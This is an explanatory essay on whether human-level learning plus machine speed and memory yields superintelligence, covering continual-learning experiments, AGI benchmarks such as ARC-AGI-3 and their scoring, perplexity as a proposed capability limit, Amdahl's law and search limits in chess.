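*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a model can keep learning by taking notes. After each task, the model writes a few short memories to keep in its context window and detailed documentation to look up when needed. Suppose the window holds a million tokens (pieces of words), the current task needs half of them, and each day's work adds 10,000 tokens of memories. The remaining space then lasts 50 days, by which time a better model may be available to use the notes and compress them. The post concedes that notes give a model information without making it more intelligent, but says that experience doesn't make adults more intelligent either. It argues that people need to change their long-term memory only because their working memory is so small.

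*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, another forum post, expresses more doubt. It says that models often generalise from a few examples within a session about as efficiently as people do, but lose everything when it ends, like a patient with amnesia who relies on a diary. It suggests that learning from context only recombines ideas the model already has, whereas changing the weights could form new ones. A research post by NVIDIA makes the related point that people improve with experience even though they remember its details badly. This is a serious objection to treating notes as a complete substitute for changing the weights. A new employee can write down that a client prefers German, but a radiologist would find it hard to write down how to see a faint fracture.

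Some researchers have widened the term to cover both approaches. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) includes changes to the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system can learn through changes to its memory while its weights stay fixed. Chollet's definition allows this too, because his learner may update its internal state in any way. The important quantity is how much skill the system gains from a given amount of experience, which several groups tried to measure in 2026.

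*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems sequences of related problems in six fields. In one, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels, and scores more for using fewer exploratory queries. A good learner works out the labels early, then notices when the database changes halfway through. To separate learning from existing ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience. The best one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement. Systems with purpose-built memories generally did worse than this simple method, and a common failure was to hold on to early mistakes despite feedback. The 25.4% is relative to a perfect score, which a person might not come near either, so it doesn't show how far the systems were from human level.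 The researchers also didn't test changes to the weights.

Two other experiments did, and their results seem at first to conflict. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trained a small model on three unrelated subjects in turn: software tool use, finance and biology. Rewriting only the model's instructions improved its finance results by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. A method that changed the model's weights while keeping its behaviour close to what it had been was the only one to finish at or above its starting level in all three subjects. But this method was poor at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) did that best.

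Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, found a larger benefit from context. They tested another small model on 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one software library or taking measurements in a simulated laboratory. Without learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Its success rate rose to 37.0% when reinforcement learning changed its weights, 49.4% when it kept records of earlier attempts in its context window, and 51.6% with both. The gain from adding reinforcement learning to the records is small compared with the uncertainty in the averages, though it helped with all four ways of choosing which records to keep.

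The experiments probably had different results because the models had to learn different things. In the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, each sequence of tasks took place in one setting, where old records stayed useful, much as they do for an employee in one office. In the other study, the subjects had little in common, and the method that failed carried forward only a set of instructions. On the database tasks, models that relied on records also increasingly submitted answers without first running a query, though reinforcement learning largely reversed this. Notes may therefore be enough to learn one workplace, while a machine that must master many trades, like the hypothetical system, has a greater need for changes to its weights.

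Unlike human experience, notes can be passed directly from one model to another within an organisation. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that the experience its agents had stored was useful to other models as well. Changing the weights safely is harder, though there has been progress. Google's experimental Hope model updates some of its parts quickly and others slowly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which models learned Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers. Models using ordinary learning from context lost much of their Manchu after learning Kalamang, while a version with three speeds of updating kept nearly all of it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the approach was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

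In November 2026 a team led by Jiajun Fan let a model edit its own weights. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that the model compared the mathematics answers it had finished with those that had run out of space, found an internal pattern that distinguished the two groups, and weakened that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks the work could come to be seen as a major turning point. The result is striking, but correcting a fault in a subject the model already knew is a much smaller achievement than learning a new trade.

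By late 2026, AI systems could learn usefully from experience with their weights frozen, and changing the weights as well sometimes helped. None of these experiments compared them with a person learning a job over months, which was the comparison behind Patel's original complaint. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences, of a few dozen problems each, are shorter than the periods of work that may matter in practice.

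## How tests of general intelligence treat speed and memory

Some tests of general intelligence set a human standard, unlike the experiments on continual learning. But to support premise 1, a test must also separate learning ability from speed and memory. Otherwise a machine could score highly because of the speed and memory advantages in premise 2.

### Universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence. As *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) recounts, they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this phrase into a formula:

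Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be a maze, a card game or anything else that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment, the same notion of complexity that Chollet later used. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of K(μ) halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

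Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.4 in the other scores 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125. On a computer a million times faster, it would still score 0.1125, because the environment waits for each action and the expected reward V depends only on which actions the agent picks. The measure ignores computing time, and its highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical learner that no computer can fully run.

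Memory affects the score only through the reward. An agent can base each action on everything that has happened so far, and one that forgets where the exit of a maze was will collect less reward. But an agent that remembers the maze and reasons badly about it might collect equally little and get the same score. The formula doesn't measure learning separately either. An agent starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it usually has to learn, but an agent with built-in good moves for the simplest environments could get the same reward with less learning.

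The hypothetical system's speed would not raise its score on the universal intelligence measure. It would score higher than a person only to the extent that its memory helped it choose better actions. As with Chollet's formula, nobody could calculate the score exactly, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this among the measure's major limitations. One advantage over most practical tests is that the scale continues past human level.

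### Separate marks for speed and memory

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and offers a score for actual models. The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 points counts as an AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on human ability tests.

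Four of the ten abilities tested involve speed or memory: speed itself, working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval. Together they make up 40% of the score. Many of the tasks are easy for a person. To test working memory, an examiner might give the model a few nonsense words and ask for them in alphabetical order. To test storage, the examiner might ask about yesterday's conversation. In one speed task, the model has 60 seconds to copy as much of a passage as it can.

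GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57 points, against 27 for GPT-4. It got all 10 points for mathematics and 7 for reasoning about new problems, but 4 each for working memory and retrieval, 3 for speed and none for storage. The storage score matters most for premise 1 because the paper describes storage as the capability to continually learn new information, and a model without that capability could be excellent at mathematics but unable to learn a job.

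The total score can hide such a gap. If two systems each scored 90 points, one could have no points for speed and the other none for memory storage. The first could still learn a trade slowly, but the second would have to start over each day because it couldn't retain what it had learned. The ten separate scores show this difference, so they are more useful than the total for judging how well a machine learns.

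Even the profile separates the abilities imperfectly. GPT-5 handled long texts much better than GPT-4, yet both got 2 points for working memory with text. According to the paper, the improvement appeared in the marks for reading. This overlap is hard to avoid, since reading a long document requires remembering its beginning.

No system can get more than 10 points for speed. This cap usefully prevents a machine from making up for poor vision by typing very quickly. The paper also deliberately sets its standard at one well-educated person rather than the combined skills of all such people. But after enough schooling, the hypothetical system would score 100, the same as an adult who reads at an ordinary pace. That score would correctly classify it as an AGI and would not show whether its speed and memory made it anything more.

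### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The test closest to premise 1 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded. The foundation considers a system an AGI if it can learn everything that people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do. Such an AGI with superhuman speed and memory would be the hypothetical system. In the foundation's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, test-takers saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other. The foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a more ambitious test made of computer games.

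A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to learn what the objects do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. An easy opening level introduces the basics, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. Nothing moves while the player is thinking, so quick reactions don't help.

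The designers also wanted every game to be new. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Most of the games used for scoring are private, and the designers deliberately made them different from the 25 public games.

The foundation set the human standard by paying members of the public to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

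An AI's score for a level is then:

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the score is (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. Without squaring, an AI that needed twice as many actions as a person would get 50% instead of 25%, which the foundation thought too generous. To save money, the foundation stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the AI that needs 100 actions would actually get zero.

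Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. Suppose an AI equals the human baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%. An AI can get some extra credit for beating the baseline on a level, but its score for a game can't exceed 100%. The final score is the average over all games.

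When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test on 25 March, it announced that humans score 100%. At least two out of ten people solved each game, but many people gave up on some games. The baseline for each level leaves out anyone who didn't complete it. OpenAI later estimated from the records of play that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A score of 100% therefore means finishing every level about as efficiently as a typical successful player, which is well above the average participant's performance.

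### From half a per cent to 100%

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A player that completed only the first level of every five-level game, at human efficiency, would have scored 6.7%, so the leading models were failing at almost everything. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation then studied 160 runs by the next generation of models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which still scored below 1%. The foundation attributed their failures to three recurring kinds of error.

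Progress after that was extremely fast, as ARC Prize's *Results* page shows. The table combines figures from that page with the foundation's September figures for GPT-6 Astra and the figures Faisal (2026) reported in December in *ARC Prize 2026*. It separates two kinds of harness. The standard one lets a model carry forward only notes it has written for itself, while the other preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories.

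| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

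The results page doesn't list the harness used for Claude Opus 5, but it was probably the standard one, since ARC Prize announced only in September that it would report results from both harnesses. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 when the harness preserves its reasoning, but behind it when each model has to rely on its own notes.

### What two memory settings did

OpenAI had drawn attention to the harness in July. Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could hardly play simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to memory. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The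 harness also began deleting the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and the older part of a long history was summarised ("compaction") instead of deleted. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It spent less time reasoning before each move because it could build on its earlier reasoning.

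OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score for its own model, but the foundation's tests of GPT-6 Astra confirmed that the effect was large. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation varied how much reasoning the model did as well as which harness it used:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
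| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

This comparison comes closer than anything else in the three measures to separating the effects of thinking and memory, because it changes one while holding the other fixed. With the better memory, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference, though scores were so close to 100% that more thinking had little room to help. With the standard harness, the score more than tripled between low and maximum effort, which suggests that extra thinking partly made up for what the model had forgotten. Oddly, the model scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning, perhaps because a model that does all its thinking in its visible reply loses less when the harness discards the rest.

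ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same interface, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. The harness is reasonable for comparing models with one another, but it seems too harsh for comparing them with humans, because the people tested in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who forgot every plan after each move and had only scribbled notes to go on would probably do badly too, but that wouldn't show that they were a poor learner.

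The foundation's deeper worry about harnesses is that engineers can put their own intelligence into them. Its report describes a Duke University harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another game. The researchers had built their harnesses around a few of the public games, and the strategies didn't carry over reliably. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a more general harness that made models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play, and use it to plan. It reached 99% on the public games with the models' weights unchanged. However, when a game scored below 80, the harness reran it with another model or setting and kept the better result, whereas the human testers had one attempt.

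Unlike either of these, keeping a model's reasoning provides no information about the games and no strategy for solving them, so it is hard to see how it could add an engineer's intelligence to the model's. ARC Prize apparently came to accept that both comparisons are useful, and since September it has published both scores, each labeled.

### What the score leaves out

*ARC-AGI-3* presents the number of actions as a single proxy for time, computing power, data and risk. The number represents data and risk fairly well, because a player who needs fewer actions has seen less of the game and has had fewer chances to lose. But the rules count only actions that affect the game, not reasoning steps, tool use or retries inside the model, so a player could think for a second or a month before each action and get the same score.

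Speed therefore has no direct effect on the score, just as it has none on universal intelligence, but it can have an indirect one. A player that thinks a thousand times faster can test many more explanations between moves without delaying the game. It may then need fewer moves to find the right one, which would make it more sample-efficient. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar use of extra computation in the contest on the earlier puzzles. The year's defining theme was the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one puzzle, using more computation but no more examples.

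To exclude this exchange completely, a test would have to give the machine and the person the same amount of thinking per move, but nobody knows what would count as the same amount for a brain and a language model. The scores by reasoning effort give a partial answer, because GPT-6 Astra reached 96.7% with its reasoning switched off. Long deliberation therefore can't be the main explanation for its success on these games.

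Spending doesn't affect the score either. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Most of that was for their time, since the energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. The model therefore cost far more per game than a person and probably used far more energy.

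The largest omission from the ARC-AGI-3 score is prior training. The score counts only what happens from the first move on, although Chollet's own formula lowers a learner's score if the learner already knew part of the solution. Human players also arrive with years of experience, often including video games, and the designers tried to make that experience equally unhelpful to everyone. But a company can train a model on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

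There is evidence that something like this happened with the earlier puzzles. While testing Google's Gemini 3, the foundation noticed that the model used the right code numbers for the colours, although nobody had told it the code or named the test. The report explains how a company could go much further by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. Little in the real test would then be new to the model. Keeping the test private doesn't prevent this if the private puzzles resemble the public ones, so the foundation deliberately made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different. It also doesn't give official scores to systems made specially for the test, though it can't inspect everything that went into a commercial model's training.

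The result is strong, although these omissions limit what it supports. With preserved reasoning and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is evidence of at least human-level learning by one measure, the number of interactions needed with something unfamiliar. Premise 1 requires the same result on nearly every cognitive task that people can learn, including trades that take years to learn, with the system and people starting from similar relevant knowledge.

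### What ARC Prize concluded

Before the launch, the foundation expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines. It thought that even an AI that solved a game might have to explore much more than a person. This was true of methods that try moves more or less blindly. But once the leading models understood how a game worked, they generally finished it about as efficiently as people do.

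GPT-6 Astra's notes help to explain how. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let it run code, and it built its own tools. For one maze game it wrote a navigation program, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against what it saw. That experiment measured the model and its tools together, and ARC Prize points out that the human testers had no such tools, not even a scratch pad.

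By ARC Prize's original criterion, an AI beats ARC-AGI-3 if it is at least as efficient as humans on games it is seeing for the first time, averaged over the private set. ARC Prize acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra had met this criterion and called it a major milestone. It didn't call the model an AGI, and said it had always denied that a perfect score would prove AGI, because the games are small, their rules are fixed, the same action always has the same result, and each level has a definite goal. Real work is often open-ended, and a new employee may have to find out what the goal ought to be.

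Chollet reviewed the September post before publication. The post's conclusion is consistent with his foundation's definition, since learning to play short games efficiently is a small part of acquiring any skill a human can. Critics may object that the foundation moves the target whenever a machine reaches it. The foundation openly says that it does, because it designs each test to find abilities that people have and current AI lacks. A new test therefore doesn't show that the old result was meaningless, but passing any one test can support premise 1 only for the abilities that test covers.

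The next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will concern the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. In September the foundation was also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself. Both subjects have less to do with how efficiently an ordinary person learns, and many people would do badly at inventing something new. If the foundation keeps an average adult as its standard, the human baseline may be harder to set than it was for the games.

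### Perplexity as a scale above human level

The scales in *A Definition of AGI* and ARC-AGI-3 both stop near human level, so neither could show how far a superintelligence was above us. On ARC-AGI-3, a system that uses half as many actions as humans on every level gets the same 100% as one that uses just as many. Limiting that distance requires a different scale. When Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 that AI labs agree on such limits, they suggested using perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

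Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The calculation uses only the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = 2^(−average of log₂ p)

If those probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their base-2 logarithms would be −1, −2 and −3, with an average of −2. The perplexity would then be 4, meaning the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 would be perfect prediction. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it can keep improving after a model has passed human level.

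Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is plausible because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, can teach it to solve harder problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab that had reached its perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way.

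The results on ARC-AGI-3 support the objection that perplexity misses a great deal. Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% without altering the model's weights, so its perplexity on any given passage would have stayed the same. Faster hardware and extra copies wouldn't change perplexity either. Better memory might lower it, since a model predicts a text more easily if it has memorised the text or can see more of what came before. But if the hypothetical system owed most of its advantage over people to speed and copying, a limit on perplexity would hardly restrict it.

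A limit on how far AI may exceed human ability also requires a human baseline, and perplexity doesn't provide an obvious one. People rarely practise assigning probabilities to the next word of a text, and an excellent surgeon may be bad at it. Even an exact measurement of a model's perplexity wouldn't show how far the model's ability exceeds the surgeon's.

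## What faster thinking adds

Premise 3 is that speed, memory and copying would turn human-level learning into performance far above any human's. We can isolate the effect of speed by imagining a capable person's mind running 1,000 times faster, with nothing else changed. The table counts only working hours.

| Amount of human thinking | Time the fast mind needs |
|---|---|
| A working day (8 hours) | 29 seconds |
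| A working year (2,000 hours) | 2 hours |
| Five years of study (10,000 hours) | 10 hours |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 3 days and 8 hours |

If it never rested, it would fit 24,000 hours of thought into one day, or about twelve working years.

Some work improves at once. If a court orders a reply to a 500-page filing by nine the next morning, a lawyer who receives it at five in the afternoon has to skim. The fast mind has the equivalent of eight working years, so it can read every case the filing cites and redraft the reply many times. It also gains on long chains of reasoning, where dividing the steps among colleagues wouldn't save time. A proof that would take a mathematician twenty years would take the fast mind 40 hours. Studying is quicker too, though sample efficiency stays the same. At 250 words a minute, a person needs over 13 hours to read a 200,000-word textbook, and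 the fast mind needs 48 seconds.

Other people don't speed up, however. A colleague who speaks 150 words a minute would give the fast mind nearly seven minutes of thinking time per word. The blog post *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a customer support agent, who can converse only as quickly as the customer.

### Waiting for the world

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. It applies equally well to a project. If thinking takes up a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, then:

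overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

A ten-month project might consist of six months of thinking and four months of waiting for deliveries, replies and test results. If the thinking were 1,000 times as fast, it would take less than four and a half hours, but the waiting would still take four months. The whole project would be done about 2.5 times as fast, or 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.0006). If thinking made up 99% of the project, it would be done about 91 times as fast, or 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.00099).

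| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

When thinking takes up 60% of the time a task needs, a tenfold speed-up in thinking already gives most of the possible benefit. Speed-ups in the thousands matter only for work that involves almost no waiting.

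These figures assume that the fast mind does the same work as a person and finishes sooner. It could instead keep thinking during the four months of waiting, which would give it over 300 years' worth of extra thought. The project would still finish only 2.5 times sooner, but the result might be much better. The formula doesn't cover how much the extra thought would improve it.

Software can come close to the bottom of the table, because a computer can test a program without waiting for anyone. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite it. With Claude it took 11 days, which is about 33 times faster. Sumner works for Anthropic, which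 owns Bun.

He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and two more copies, told to find faults, reviewed each piece of code. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the writing at about two days, after which none of the code would compile into a working program. Claude then took about 12 hours to fix some 1,600 errors, and most of the remaining time went on getting the tests to pass and tidying up. Even if the writing had taken no time, the project would have lasted about nine days.

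The translation worked. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, notes that Anthropic's coding tool has used the new version since June and that "barely anyone noticed". He estimates that the work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. But Sumner finished in 11 days thanks in good part to parallel copies, as well as speed. The job was also unusually well specified, because the old program showed what the new one should do and a test suite with a million checks exposed mistakes. The port is good evidence that AI can do a year of competent work in days, but it isn't much evidence about whether speed lets a mind do work that is too hard for people.

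### Can thinking replace experiments?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued in 2008 that most important problems belong nearer the top of the table. His essay *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, is named for the idea that problems can be solved just by thinking about them hard enough. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster thinker can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

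The core logic is sound. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, illustrates it with a man who has three siblings and reveals that the first is male and the second female. No intelligence, however great, could deduce the third sibling's sex from that, even with a thousand years of thought, but it could find out by asking.

The essay *Think Twice* (2013) replies that the necessary data often exist for a long time before anyone uses them properly. The ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. The essay also lists four ways to get experimental results sooner: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once, and choose more useful ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand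 to learn.

That ratio is realistic in some cases. Suppose a chemist wants to find the weakest of 1,000 concentrations that kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing upwards from the weakest could take nearly twenty years. Testing the middle concentration first, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on, would take at most ten weeks. With enough laboratory space, the chemist could test all 1,000 at once and finish in a week. But an ordinary chemist already knows both methods, so a fast mind would gain an advantage only where the better plan is hard to find.

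Running fewer experiments would shorten the ten-month project considerably. If the fast mind planned well enough to halve the four months of waiting, the project would go five times as fast as at human speed, instead of 2.5 times. Making its thinking another thousand times faster would save only a few more hours. The 2026 paper *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* argues that even where physical experiments limit the pace, AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no individual could match.

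Fast minds could also replace some experiments with simulations. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, answered that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that scientists have to test in real time whether the omission matters. He accepted that simulations help narrow down the most promising paths. Protein folding gives some support to both sides. In 2008 Kelly dismissed a scenario in which an AI solved it within hours. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements do, so biologists can now often skip the measurement. But AlphaFold 2 had learned from a large collection of protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining by experiment.

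Kelly and his critic disagree less than they seem to. Kelly expected AI to speed up discovery significantly but denied that discoveries would come instantly, and *Think Twice* accepts that experiments are necessary. Its best examples, such as Einstein's discovery of special relativity, concern ingenuity, and it is unclear whether an ordinary mind would make such discoveries by thinking for longer. The reply is therefore a weaker defence of speed alone than of superintelligence in general.

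Scientists who use AI already report that testing has become the slower part of their work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Codreanu told Gamble that some kinds of work still hold back progress, and that AI may remain weak at them. Hall notes the same gap in Scientific American's report on the survey, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

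A growing backlog of untested ideas doesn't mean that science is slowing down, because a researcher with fifty ideas can pick a better one than a researcher with five, provided they can tell which is better. In Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, although everyone in the study had signed up for a ChatGPT plan and was probably keener on AI than most scientists. Medicine will be among the slowest fields to benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that AI can easily propose new drug molecules, but testing them is slow and expensive.

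### Searching further ahead

Extra speed may achieve little even when the thinker doesn't have to wait for anything. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move ahead means considering 35 positions, looking two moves ahead (one by each player) means 35 × 35 = 1,225, and looking four moves ahead means about 1.5 million. A program that examined every possibility could therefore look fewer than two moves further ahead if it became 1,000 times faster, and fewer than four if it became a million times faster.

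Other problems grow faster still. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. If a program takes an hour to check every route through 20 cities, the same program running 1,000 times faster could check every route through 22 cities in that time, but not 23. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that a couple of hundred cities would defeat computers millions of times more powerful than the best supercomputers. That is true only if the computer checks every route. Mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points, using methods that rule out most routes without examining them.

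Chess programs save work in a similar way. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering another. If the first reply it examines wins the program's queen, the program can reject the second move without examining the other replies. This is called alpha-beta pruning, and *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) points out that it never changes which move the program finally chooses. At its best, it reduces the effective number of options per move from 35 to about 6.

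In a long enough search, that reduction saves more time than any fixed increase in speed. To look ten moves ahead, a program that considers 35 options per move has to examine about 46 million times as many positions as one that considers 6, and the ratio grows with each further move. A faster computer shortens the search by the same factor however far ahead the program looks. Modern programs prune much more aggressively. According to *Useful data*, a page on the wiki of the leading chess program Stockfish, version 10 has to examine about 338 times as many positions as version 17 to reach a depth of 49 moves. Version 17 achieves some of this by skipping moves that might occasionally matter, so equal depth doesn't guarantee equally good play.

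In problems that grow less steeply, speed can make up for a clumsy method. *Intermediate Superintelligence* retells an old story in which the mathematician John von Neumann is given a puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. How far does the fly travel? The easy solution is that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. The hard solution is to add up the fly's successive trips of 12 miles, 2.4 miles, 0.48 miles and so on. Von Neumann supposedly answered immediately, and when the questioner guessed that he had heard the trick before, he replied that he had summed the series.

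A mind 1,000 times faster than a person's could often do the same, because many clever shortcuts save a person only hours or weeks, but not where the shortcut saves a factor of 46 million. It would have to find the shortcut itself in those cases, and its speed would give it more time to look. People of ordinary speed invented alpha-beta pruning, so a fast mind of the same ability, unlike Vinge's fast dog, could presumably make such inventions sooner.

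### What extra time buys in chess

Chess is convenient for measuring how thinking time affects the quality of play, because players have numerical ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64%, counting a draw as half a win, according to a 2018 post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. A 400-point lead corresponds to about 91%.

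Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small neural network to play chess, then varied only how much it could search before each move. The network alone gives something like a player's first impression, and the search checks what might happen next.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
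| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Increasing the number of searches 1,000-fold, from 100 to 100,000, adds 795 Elo points. On the usual Elo formula, the player with more searches would score about 99% against the other. But the benefit shrinks quickly, from about 141 points per doubling between 100 and 1,000 searches to 41 between 10,000 and 100,000.

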